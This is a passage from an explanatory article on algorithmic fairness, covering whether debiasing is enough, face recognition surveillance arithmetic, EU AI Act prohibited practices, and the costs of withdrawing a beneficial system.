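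It is legally unclear how hard a company must search, and federal enforcement has weakened. An April 2025 executive order directed agencies to give low priority to cases based on disproportionate harm. Individuals can still sue under the employment statute, which the order did not repeal.

### Systems that should not be used

Some critics reject an assumption behind every remedy discussed so far, that a system should be used once it works equally well for everyone. Partnership on AI's *Fairer Algorithmic Decision-Making and Its Consequences* cites arguments that debiasing addresses only some kinds of bias and can distract from more serious harms. *Bias in the Machine?* also denies that statistical parity or technical correction alone can make a system fair, and cites Hooker's essay in support. Hooker's own conclusion is narrower, asking developers to take responsibility for their models as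 well as their data without arguing against deployment.

Face recognition shows why equal error rates may not be enough. Suppose a system wrongly flags one passer-by in 10,000, whatever their group. If the police scan 100,000 people in one neighbourhood and 10,000 in another, they will wrongly flag about ten people in the first and one in the second. Better accuracy would reduce both numbers, but would also make the system better at tracking people who have done nothing wrong. People who object to mass surveillance would therefore still have reason to object to a system with equal error rates.

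The AI Act follows this reasoning for some uses. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amended Act, counts ten prohibited practices. One is building face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras, which is illegal even if the resulting system works equally well for every group. The two newest bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026, cover systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. Unlike the article on data, these bans list a system's "design, training, architecture" among the things that can make a provider liable.

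Refusing to deploy a system can also do harm. If a program finds a disease more often than doctors do in every group, withdrawing it because it still works better for some groups than others would leave every group worse off. The decision therefore depends on what the system is for and what would replace it, and a developer can't learn either of these by retraining the model.
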